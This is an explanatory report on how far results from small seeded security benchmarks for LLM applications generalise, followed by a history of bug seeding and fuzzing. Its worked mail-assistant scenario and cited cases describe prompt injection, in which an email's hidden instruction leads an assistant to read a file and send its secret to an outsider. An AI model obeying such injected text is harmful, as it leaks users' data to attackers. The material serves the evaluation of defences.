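# External validity of seeded security benchmarks for LLM-based applications

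## What is a seeded security benchmark, and what would it mean for its results to hold elsewhere?

A seeded security benchmark is a set of software test cases whose makers know in advance where the vulnerabilities are. They either write flaws into an application or rebuild flaws already disclosed in real software, and they supply an exploit or an annotation for each one so that anybody can recheck it. Researchers then run attacks, defences or scanning tools against the set and count how often they succeed. This report concerns benchmarks that contain LLM-based applications, in which the output of a large language model (LLM) helps decide what the program shows, stores, calls or executes. Examples include a mail assistant and a chatbot that queries a company's database.

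Each test case is a seeded scenario. A planted vulnerability is a flaw written for the test. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) uses planted vulnerabilities in TicketOracle, a small web application built for five attack scenarios and run with seven models. How easily the attacks worked varied considerably between models. A reproduced vulnerability is a flaw that occurred in real software and that the benchmark's makers rebuilt in a fixed version of that software. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes 72 of these, drawn from public disclosures about 12 open-source agent projects. An organic vulnerability is a flaw that developers introduced unintentionally, whether or not anyone has found it. Reproduced vulnerabilities started out organic, but someone had to find and publish them before a benchmark could include them.

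Seeded security benchmarks usually contain a few dozen scenarios, and readers often assume the scores apply to the applications that companies run. Whether that assumption is justified depends on external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for applications, attacks, outcome measures and settings other than the ones tested.

### How an LLM-based application is built, and where it can break

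A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so developers build applications by surrounding it with ordinary code. The code assembles a prompt, which normally contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and often retrieved data such as documents, web pages, database rows or emails. It also gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as "read a file" or "send a message". To use a tool, the model outputs a request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding code executes the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Some applications get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to language-model applications through a shared interface, the Model Context Protocol. Permissions determine which folders and tables the executing code may access and which recipients it may contact.

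All this text reaches the model in one stream, and nothing structural distinguishes an email body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's own instruction (Shaw, 2026, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*). An outsider who can get text into the retrieved data can therefore try prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first among the vulnerabilities of LLM applications.

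Injected text does damage only when it leads to an operation such as file modification, a privileged API call or command execution. Liang and colleagues call these sensitive operations, and they define an attack path as a feasible chain from a value that the attacker controls to one of them. The value enters a direct path through an interface such as a chat box or an API, and an indirect path when the application retrieves it from an outside source such as a document. Showing that a path exists requires checking every link, because a program can have an open input channel and a dangerous tool with no path between them.

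The flaw in an LLM-based application is often a conventional one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts model output too much, rather than creating the underlying flaw itself. That component might be a web page that renders the model's HTML unfiltered, or a backend that returns any record without checking whether the user may see it (missing authorisation). Risky configuration can also be the flaw. In one case they describe, a chatbot's database account had permission to run any kind of statement on every table, so a plain-English request to dump the users table became a working query.

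In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and kept 116 as relevant to LLMs. In 41 of those, the exploit works only with the model's participation. The other 75 are ordinary weaknesses in LLM software, such as a request that can reach files outside its permitted folder. Of the 41, 27 involve code or queries that the model generates and the application executes, 7 involve the model's choice of a tool or its arguments, and 7 involve careless display or parsing of model output. These counts cover published records for projects on one bug-bounty platform's list, so they reflect what people have looked for and reported, which may differ from the vulnerabilities that exist.

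### A worked scenario: the mail assistant

Suppose a benchmark maker wants a scenario with an indirect path. She starts with a mail assistant that can read the user's inbox, open files in the user's documents folder and send mail. The file tool is meant for answering questions about old invoices. She plants the vulnerability by leaving two gaps. The file tool opens anything in the folder, and the send tool accepts any recipient without asking the user to confirm.

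Then she fills the inbox with a dozen harmless messages and one from a stranger. The stranger's message begins with an ordinary question about delivery dates, followed by an instruction for the assistant to open the file of account notes and send its contents to an outside address. This instruction is the attack. She also planted the vulnerability, but that is in the application, which stays the same if she swaps in a different message. The notes file holds a decoy secret, a random string that occurs nowhere else in the test environment. The user asks the assistant only to summarise this morning's mail.

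If the attack works, a run goes like this:

1. The assistant calls the mail tool, and the stranger's message enters the model's input along with the others.
2. The model writes a request to open the notes file. The code executes it, and the decoy string is now in the model's input.
3. The model writes a request to send a message containing the string to the outside address, and the code sends it.
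4. The model summarises the morning's mail, and the user sees nothing odd.
5. A separate program searches the outgoing mail for the decoy string and records a success.

That separate program is called the verifier. It runs outside the tool or attacker under test and determines whether an exploit succeeded. This separation matters most when the attacker is an AI system. In Liang and colleagues' set-up, the attacking agent can propose and execute an exploit but cannot declare it successful.

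Real test beds look much like this one. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of email agents, set up a victim account and an attacker account and stocked the victim's mailbox with synthetic billing statements and contacts. It counted data theft as successful only when the specific sensitive email arrived in the attacker's inbox. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, also use exact marker strings because these leave no doubt about what happened in a run, but they caution that such markers are not a complete claim about security. In the mail example, if the model paraphrases the notes or encodes the string before sending it, the search finds nothing and the run counts as safe. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on yes-or-no matching of end states or function calls.

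### What stays fixed and what varies

The benchmark's maker fixes the version of the application, the inbox, the wording of the instruction, the decoy and the verifier. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of multi-agent web systems, calls one run of such a setup against one scenario, under one configuration, a trial. Two trials with the same setup can still end differently, because a model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, and one early difference can lead to another sequence of tool calls. Researchers can reduce the randomness. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models at temperature zero, the setting that favours the most probable continuation. Researchers can also take the model out of the loop. Ma and colleagues replay fixed attack payloads to test whether a patch works, which makes the test of the code repeatable but doesn't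 measure how readily a model would have produced the payload.

Where the model stays in, the usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated model, attack and budget:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempts}}$$

If the decoy leaks in 3 of 10 trials, the rate is 30%. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, adds a stricter figure for repeated exposure. With $n$ trials, of which $c$ go well, the estimated chance that $k$ trials in a row all go well is

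$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The mail assistant resisted the attack in 7 of 10 trials, so its estimated chance of resisting three hostile emails in a row is 35/120, or about 29%.

### Three claims that one result may have to carry

Three leaks in ten trials can end up as evidence for quite different statements, and the support they need differs just as much.

A benchmark result can show that a flaw is possible. A single verified leak is enough to show this for the application tested, without any sampling theory. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated such a flaw in a product in public use. An injection in the title of an email to a Gmail account caused Google's Gemini assistant to send mail data out through the web browser. But ten trials without a leak would not show that the flaw is impossible.

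Another claim is that a tool or defence performs at a certain level. For a scanner, the natural measures are recall, the share of known vulnerabilities it finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real vulnerabilities. For an attack or defence, the measure is the attack success rate. Liang and colleagues report that their auditing system found and exploited 59.3% of the 72 reproduced vulnerabilities, averaged over three runs, against 38.4% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46.3% for Codex with a matched token budget. These figures describe performance on those 72 flaws, and calling the system a better auditor extends the claim to flaws outside the set.

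*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this same distinction. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity, which is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which distribution of attack goals the test cases represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. Its running example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own safety rules, but the argument applies to the mail assistant with little change. Benchmark makers, however, seldom draw their cases from a defined population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any part of selecting their test items. A benchmark with only a few dozen scenarios also has a wide margin of error from chance.

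The most ambitious claim is about prevalence among deployed applications, meaning the share of a defined population of applications that has a given vulnerability at a given time. Estimating prevalence requires a target population, which is the set of applications the claim is about, and a sampling frame, which is the list from which the studied applications are drawn. A seeded benchmark has neither. The maker of the mail scenario put the flaw there herself, and if she builds forty more scenarios in the same way, all of them will be vulnerable. The 30% does not measure prevalence either. Even as an average over many deployed mail assistants, it would be equally consistent with every assistant leaking three times in ten and with three assistants in ten leaking every time.

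### Internal, construct and external validity

Social scientists developed a vocabulary for these problems. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, trace it to a 1957 article by Campbell. He distinguished internal validity (whether the experimental stimulus made a difference in a specific instance) from external validity (the populations, settings and variables to which the effect generalises).

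In the mail scenario, the stimulus is the stranger's instruction, and internal validity requires that this instruction, and nothing else, caused the leak. The obvious control is a run without the instruction. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that pairs an ordinary user task with an injected one, supports this directly, and *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) used it to run each case once clean and once under attack. Internal validity also fails if the instruction never reaches the model. Shaw audited a prompt-injection benchmark in which this had happened to 39 of 43 attack texts, yet the software counted every run as an attack trial. A low attack success rate from such runs could be mistaken for robustness, so *From Monoliths to Swarms* reports both how often the agent encountered the attack and how often the attack succeeded.

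Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In the same audit, the benchmark's scorer recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. Scoring the mail assistant this way would count every message it sends as a leak, including the reply its user asked for. When Shaw rescored the same recorded runs by the arguments of each call, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. This is a single-author preprint about one benchmark, so it shows how large such an error can be but not how common it is.

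Both checks come before any question about other applications. If the instruction did not cause the leak in the test, there is no effect to generalise, a point that *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) makes for experiments of every kind. But passing both checks does not show that the effect holds outside the test. That is a question of external validity, which Shadish and colleagues define as the validity of inferences about whether a cause-effect relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) formalises the same four dimensions under the names populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In a benchmark the "persons" are applications, so "units" is a more neutral term.

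| Dimension | In the mail scenario | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Units | This assistant, with its code, tools and model | Another company's assistant, or this one with a different model |
| Treatments | The wording and position of the instruction, and the number of attempts | An attacker who rewrites the message after every failure |
| Outcomes | The exact decoy string in outgoing mail | A paraphrased secret, a leak through a web link, a deleted file |
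| Settings | A dozen messages, no mail filter, a user who is not watching | A crowded inbox behind a company filter that holds back suspicious mail |

Some of these assignments depend on the question. If the benchmark tests a defence, the defence is the treatment and the attack is one of the test conditions. The model could count as part of the setting, but classing it under units makes clear that an assistant with a new model is a new unit, even if its code is unchanged. Prevalence fits the scheme least well because it is a proportion, not a causal effect. The definition of Shadish and colleagues does not strictly cover it, so the broader wording at the start of this section is meant to include it.

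Assessing external validity also requires specifying where the result is meant to hold. The 30% might carry over well to other assistants built on the same model with the same unguarded send tool, but badly to assistants that ask the user before every message to a new address. A result from the field may also fail to generalise, so Shadish and colleagues warn against confusing the internal-external distinction with the one between laboratory and field. The attack on Gemini took place in a real product with real mail tools, but it involved only one assistant at one point in its history.

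## What can a small set of scenarios establish by itself?

A few dozen scenarios are enough to show that a flaw is possible. They can partly support a claim about how well a tool or defence performs, but they cannot support any claim about how common the flaw is.

### One verified exploit

If the mail assistant leaks the decoy string even once, then an assistant with the same code, model and permissions can leak a file to a stranger who is able to email the assistant. This conclusion doesn't cover the next version of the assistant or an attacker who can't reach the inbox, and it doesn't hold if the verifier made a mistake. One success in a thousand attempts shows that a leak is possible just as well as nine in ten would, although the company running the assistant would care a great deal about the difference.

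### Claims that stay inside the set

A performance claim needs no sampling theory if it covers only the scenarios tested. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *AGENT AUDIT* that their scanner for the code and configuration of LLM-based applications found 40 of 42 annotated vulnerabilities in 22 code samples. This claim covers only those 42 vulnerabilities, and Chouldechova and colleagues call such claims descriptive. They distinguish them from inferential claims, which extend a result to a wider population, and from evaluative claims, which add a judgement such as "superior".

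Descriptive statements are enough for a regression test, in which a developer reruns the same scenarios after every change to see whether an old exploit works again. But the model's behaviour is partly random, so results can differ between runs by chance. Suppose the mail assistant's developer rewords its standing instructions, and the next ten trials produce no leaks after the previous ten produced three. If the true leak rate was 15% all along, ten trials would produce no leaks about one time in five, so the new wording may have had no effect.

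A fixed set also supports comparisons between tools. Zhang and colleagues ran two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on the same samples as Agent Audit. Of the 42 vulnerabilities, 30 were detected only by Agent Audit and none only by Semgrep, so Agent Audit clearly has the higher recall of those two on this set. Such comparisons require every tool to be run on every case. Bandit's 11 detections and 26 misses cover only 37 vulnerabilities, which gives its published recall of 29.7%; over all 42 it would be 26.2%. Whether Agent Audit is the better scanner is still a matter of judgment, even on this set, because it raised six false alarms and the other two raised none.

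When results are less lopsided, researchers often use McNemar's test. It sets aside the cases on which two systems agree and gives the probability that fair coin flips would split the disagreements at least as unevenly. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) used it in *NetInjectBench* to compare defences for agents that help run computer networks. They hid instructions in tickets, logs and chat messages and counted how often the agent took an unsafe action. They ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small models, for a total of 240 instances. One defence, static allowlisting, forbids the tool that changes network configuration. Another, spotlighting, puts markers around the untrusted text and tells the model to treat it only as evidence. Only static allowlisting failed in 2 instances, and only spotlighting failed in 34. Fair coin flips would very rarely produce such an uneven split.

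Pairing helps because a hard case tends to be hard for both systems, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers by problem and averaging over repeated attempts lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. The systems must also face the same conditions. If one attacker gets a single attempt and the other gets the best of fifty, their success rates are not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

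### More runs or more scenarios

Two different kinds of chance affect a benchmark score. The model may behave differently the next time it faces the same scenario, and the benchmark's maker might have written different scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the second kind into language-model evaluation by treating test questions as random draws from a "super-population" that nobody has seen. Suppose there are $n$ scenarios with $K$ runs of each, and let $x$ be the chance that the attack succeeds in a given scenario. The variance of the average score is then

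$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term measures how much the scenarios differ from one another, and the second how erratic the model is within a scenario. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6 before dividing by $K$. For a benchmark of 30 scenarios, those values give the following standard errors (the typical size of the chance error), in percentage points:

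| Runs per scenario | Error about these 30 scenarios | Error about the population of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Running each scenario 100 times instead of 10 takes ten times as much compute and barely improves knowledge of the wider population of scenarios. A paper that reports 3,000 trials on 30 scenarios has a very good estimate of how those 30 scenarios behave, but much weaker evidence about others.

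*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases its method on the same distinction. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the set and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The two need different error bars. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

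NIST uses a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution and estimates that distribution together with each model's ability. This method requires extra assumptions but often gives narrower error bars. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one of NIST's examples, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. The pattern was reversed when they judged whether arguments were logically valid. A security benchmark that runs each scenario repeatedly can use the same method to separate differences between scenarios from inconsistency within them.

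Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variance, unless the application itself uses temperature zero. In his example of true-or-false questions answered with a single word, temperature zero turns the model's 60% preference for an answer into a certainty. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the runs can't reduce the variance between questions.

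The right error bar depends on the claim. Wang accepts run-to-run noise alone only when the goal is to measure performance on those particular questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public. That is enough for a company replaying its own past incidents, but a reader who wants to know about other applications needs the wider error bar.

### An interval for 40 of 42

If Agent Audit's recall of 95.2% is treated as an estimate for a wider population of flaws, the textbook 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 102%. This interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

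The upper end is impossible because the method is meant for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated evaluations with a known success rate. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The textbook interval contained it in 92.5% with 100 test items, and less often with fewer items. When a system gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, even if the test has only ten items.

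They recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a simple Bayesian one. If a tool finds $k$ of $n$ flaws, the two ends of the 95% Wilson interval are

$$\frac{2k + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4k(n-k)/n}}{2(n + z^2)}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For a scanner that found 40 of 42 flaws, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from about 84% to 99%. This method moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, with a larger shift for smaller samples, and keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially assumes every recall is equally likely gives the same limits to the nearest percentage point. If the true recall were at the lower limit, the scanner would miss 16% of flaws, more than three times the share it missed in the benchmark.

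Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also chose the Wilson interval for a single proportion. He warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data many times. In his simulations of paired yes-or-no results, no bootstrap variant reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. For these paired results, an interval devised by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, so the choice of method is less settled than for a single proportion.

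All these intervals require the cases to be independent random draws from a defined population, which is rarely true of seeded benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took their 42 cases from reproduced public vulnerabilities, patterns seen in production code, and attacks on MCP configurations. These cases are not a random sample from any list of flaws. The range of 84% to 99% therefore describes how much chance alone could have moved the score if they had been. Any error from the choice of cases is additional, and the formula does not estimate it.

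The verifier also has to be accurate. Some benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Arawjo found that significance tests on such a model's raw yes-or-no verdicts produce too many false findings. Closer agreement between the model and human raters reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### No failures in ten scenarios

A perfect record invites the strongest conclusions, and a small one supports little. Suppose an assistant resists the attack in ten scenarios out of ten, with one run each. If attacks succeed in a share $p$ of the whole population of scenarios, the chance of seeing ten clean results is $(1-p)^{10}$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still 5% is

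$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

If an assistant passes all 10 scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. An assistant that fails in a quarter of such scenarios would still have a roughly one-in-eighteen chance of passing all 10. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 scenarios without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

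The same calculation applies to ten runs of one scenario, but the 26% then bounds only how often that scenario leaks. Ten clean runs of the stranger's email don't show how the assistant would handle a poisoned calendar entry.

### When 42 cases are worth 29

The 42 vulnerabilities in Agent Audit's benchmark are spread across 22 samples, an average of about two per sample. Flaws in the same sample share a programming language, framework and code style, so a scanner that misses one is more likely to miss another in that sample. There is a hint of this in Zhang and colleagues' results, where both misses were in a single sample written in TypeScript and Markdown rather than Python, the scanner's main target.

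Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar m - 1).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average number of cases per cluster, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 42 cases in 22 samples, $\bar m$ is 1.91. If $\rho$ is 0.5 (an assumed value, since two misses are too few to estimate it), the design effect is 1.45, and the 42 cases carry as much information as about 29 independent ones (42/1.45). The Wilson interval then widens to between 81% and 99%. If results within a sample always agreed, the 42 cases would carry only as much information as 22 independent ones. Unequal cluster sizes make the design effect somewhat larger than the formula gives.

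The correction for clustering can be much larger. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one, so the test is only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. The correction itself becomes unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that it needs about 50 clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every size they tried.

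Security benchmarks produce clusters almost automatically, because they combine a few applications with many attack texts and run every combination on several models. In *NetInjectBench*, the best defence, a policy gate, allowed no unsafe action in 240 instances, and Shayoni and colleagues report a Wilson upper bound of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. But those 240 instances are 80 scenarios, each run on three models. If the three models always behaved alike, the bound would be 4.6%.

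Counting scenarios instead of instances weakens the comparison of the policy gate with static allowlisting even more. The gate did better in 12 instances and worse in none, with a reported p-value of 0.001. The breakdown by type of risk shows that these 12 instances come from four scenarios, each of which failed on all three models. If each scenario were a coin flip, all four would point the same way one time in eight. No test is needed to show that the gate did better on the fixed set, but as evidence about other scenarios, the comparison is based on four cases.

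It also may not make sense to treat the gate's results as a matter of chance. The gate follows fixed rules and allows a configuration change only if a trusted record shows approval for that change. The attack scenarios contain no such record, so the gate's perfect result on those changes followed from how the gate and the scenarios were designed.

### Why precision does not transfer

No interval can rescue a claim about prevalence, because the benchmark's maker decided how many of the cases are vulnerable. That choice also affects a figure that people often read as a property of the tool. Precision depends on how many vulnerable cases the scanner meets. Let $r$ be its recall, $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases it flags) and $\pi$ the share of cases that are vulnerable. Then

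$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a scanner with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 applications. If 500 are vulnerable, it flags 475 of those and 25 of the secure ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 20 are vulnerable, the same scanner flags 19 of them and 49 of the 980 secure ones, so 28% of its alarms are correct. To keep 95% precision in the second case, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of its current rate.

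On its benchmark, 40 of Agent Audit's 46 reports were true, a precision of 87%. A team scanning mostly sound code should expect lower precision, but can't work out how much lower from the benchmark. That would require a false-alarm rate, which depends on the number of places where the scanner correctly raised no alarm, and source code has no natural unit for counting those places.

Recall depends on the mix of flaws, which the benchmark's maker also chose, even though $\pi$ does not appear in its definition. Semgrep's recall of 23.8% includes 10 flaws in MCP configurations, of which it found none, and 12 exposed credentials, of which it found one. Assuming the two groups do not overlap, it found 9 of the other 20 flaws, so its recall on a benchmark without those groups would have been 45%, almost twice as high. Analysts can correct a field estimate of prevalence for a detector's errors, but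 only with error rates that hold for the applications in question.

### What a hand-picked set can refute

A small set of scenarios can disprove a universal claim, even if the scenarios were chosen for their severity and not to estimate an average. A single counterexample, however it was found, is enough to show that the claim "This defence stops injected text from causing unsafe actions" is false. Deliberate selection helps here because a random sample of everyday tickets and emails might never contain the case that breaks the defence.

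In the four scenarios that defeated static allowlisting, the defence blocked the tool that changes network configuration, but the injected text led the agent to look up sensitive details of the network's layout with a different, read-only tool. Four cases are weak evidence about how often this happens in practice, but they show conclusively that blocking the one dangerous tool is not enough. The same benchmark also shows that the block can disrupt ordinary work. In ten further scenarios with a properly approved change, run on the same three models, static allowlisting stopped the change all 30 times.

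The defence's supporters can still make a narrower claim, for instance that it prevents unauthorised configuration changes. *NetInjectBench* contains no counterexample to that. They can also claim a rate, such as "fewer than 5% of attacks succeed". Hand-picked failures cannot refute a rate, because the share of real attacks they represent is unknown. Shayoni and colleagues already limit their claim about the policy gate to cases where attackers cannot alter the approval records. A scenario with a forged record would not refute that claim, but it would refute an unconditional claim that the gate is safe.

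## What did software testing learn from planting bugs?

Software engineers have planted bugs in ordinary programs since the 1970s, and several groups have checked whether planted bugs behave like organic ones. The results depend on the planting method. Bugs from one widely used tool were much easier to find than organic bugs. Bugs made by small automatic changes to code were about as easy to find as organic ones, and bugs that people wrote by hand were harder to find.

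### Estimating hidden bugs from planted ones

Planting began as a way to estimate how many bugs a program still contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills. It compares the method to capture-recapture, in which biologists mark some fish and count the marked ones in the next catch. Someone plants $S$ bugs without telling the tester where they are. The tester finds $s$ of them, along with $f$ organic bugs. If organic bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the tester has found about the same share of each, so the estimated number of organic bugs is

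$$f \times \frac{S}{s}.$$

Suppose a tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 organic ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 30 × 20/15 = 40 organic bugs, and 10 are still hidden. But if organic bugs are only half as easy to find, the tester found 37.5% of them, so there were about 80, and 50 are still hidden. The tester can't tell from these counts which estimate is right. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) states that the share of planted bugs found measures the effectiveness of testing only if those bugs represent the actual ones.

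The Air Force report already expressed doubt that all bugs are equally easy to find. It had little hard data, but it recorded the impression that some bugs are easy for any tester to find quickly, while others are consistently hard to find. It proposed sorting bugs by difficulty, which helps only if someone can assign each bug to the right category.

The estimate is also unreliable when the numbers are small. In the report's example, a program has 80 original bugs and 20 planted ones, and the tester finds 25 in all. If 5 of those are planted, the estimate is 80 original bugs, which is correct. If 4 are planted, the estimate rises to 105, and if 6 are planted, it falls to 63.

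*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions directly. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted bug each. They measured a bug's difficulty by the average time until the program failed. Planted and organic bugs both ranged widely in difficulty, which the experimenters took as support for the assumption that the two are about equally hard to find. Similar ranges are not enough for Mills's formula, because two groups with the same range can have different averages. Bugs of the same type also differed in difficulty, and a planted bug occasionally corrected an organic one.

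### How LAVA plants bugs automatically

Later researchers also planted bugs to compare tools, especially fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Counting crashes is a poor way to count bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) checked one program's crashing inputs against its later repairs and found that 57,142 inputs that a common heuristic had classed as distinct were resolved by 9 fixes. With planted bugs, researchers know which bug caused each crash.

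LAVA, introduced in 2016, plants such bugs in large numbers. It runs a program on an ordinary input file and tracks the input bytes to find ones that the program reads but hardly uses, such as a field it ignores. It then inserts code at a point the program reaches later in that run. The code compares those bytes with a fixed "magic" value and corrupts the program's memory if they match. Finally, LAVA checks that the input built to trigger the bug crashes the altered program and that ordinary inputs do not. A random guess at a four-byte magic value succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

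This procedure adds a new flaw along with the condition that triggers it. *EvilCoder* (2020) instead turns existing safe code into vulnerable code. The result may look more natural, but Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, object that EvilCoder's bugs are not guaranteed to be real. LAVA shows that each of its standard bugs is real by supplying an input that crashes the program.

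The best-known LAVA benchmark, LAVA-M, consists of four small utilities. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) lists 28, 44, 57 and 2,265 planted bugs in them, all with four-byte magic values. About 95% of the bugs are in one program, so a fuzzer's total score on LAVA-M is mostly its score on that program.

### Hundreds of planted bugs found, and no organic ones

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran the largest comparison of planted and organic bugs described here. Three of the five authors had helped to create LAVA, so the unfavourable result comes partly from the tool's own makers. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, the four in LAVA-M and 16 from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition. LAVA had planted most of the bugs in the Rode0day programs, using several variants of its method. The eight experiments used different fuzzer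 settings, and each run lasted between 24 hours and 28 days. Together, the experiments used about 733,000 hours of processor time.

Across all experiments, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs in the competition programs. Three of those programs also contained a total of 50 organic bugs that people had already reported publicly, and the fuzzers found none of them.

| Program | Planted bugs found | Reported organic bugs found |
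|---|---|---|
| file (identifies file types) | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite (database) | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump (analyses network traffic) | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| Total | 155 of 204 | 0 of 50 |

The totals for these three programs are the fairer comparison because the same fuzzers searched the same software for both kinds of bug.

### Why the planted bugs were easier

Bundt and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to where the bugs were planted. They define a program's main path as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs in the three programs, 172 were on the main path or one step away from it. This follows from LAVA's method, which inserts bugs along a route the program has already taken with an ordinary input. Consistent with this, *SAVIOR* (2019) found that every fuzzer tested reached the code containing the LAVA-M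 bugs almost immediately.

The organic bugs were further from the main path than the planted ones. To trigger two of them in `file`, a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions off that path. In SQLite, the inputs known to trigger organic bugs run through 10,454 blocks of code, including 3,507 that no fuzzer reached.

One of the competition programs, a JPEG decoder, contained 97 bugs planted further from the main path, at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached. The fuzzers found only one of them. This agrees with the location account but doesn't prove it, because some bugs of this type may be impossible to trigger.

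How a planted bug is triggered also affects whether a fuzzer finds it. AFL, a popular fuzzer, found only 15 of 861 planted bugs in a set of 24-hour runs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in the compiled program, it found 655. The list helped because the magic values that trigger LAVA's bugs are constants in the program, so AFL could try them one by one without analyzing the code any better. The trigger for an organic bug seldom appears in the program this way.

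A harder trigger helped less than its designers hoped. In one version, the product of two input values minus a third had to equal a constant, but several fuzzers set some of the values to zero or one, which reduced the equation to something close to the original comparison.

### How much the zero shows

The figure of 50 overstates how many organic bugs the fuzzers could have found. Most of these bugs corrupt memory without reliably causing a crash. Detecting them requires AddressSanitizer, a tool that turns such errors into immediate crashes, and the experiments ran without it. All 17 tcpdump bugs that Bundt and colleagues examined are in code that runs only with command-line options that the experiments didn't use, so no input file could have triggered them.

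They identify two organic bugs in `file` that were detectable without AddressSanitizer. If all 50 bugs had been detectable and the fuzzers had found none, the 95% upper bound on the share of such bugs that these fuzzers find would be about 6%. If only those two were detectable, the bound would be 78%. Later versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four organic bugs in `file`, but never more than one in a 24-hour run.

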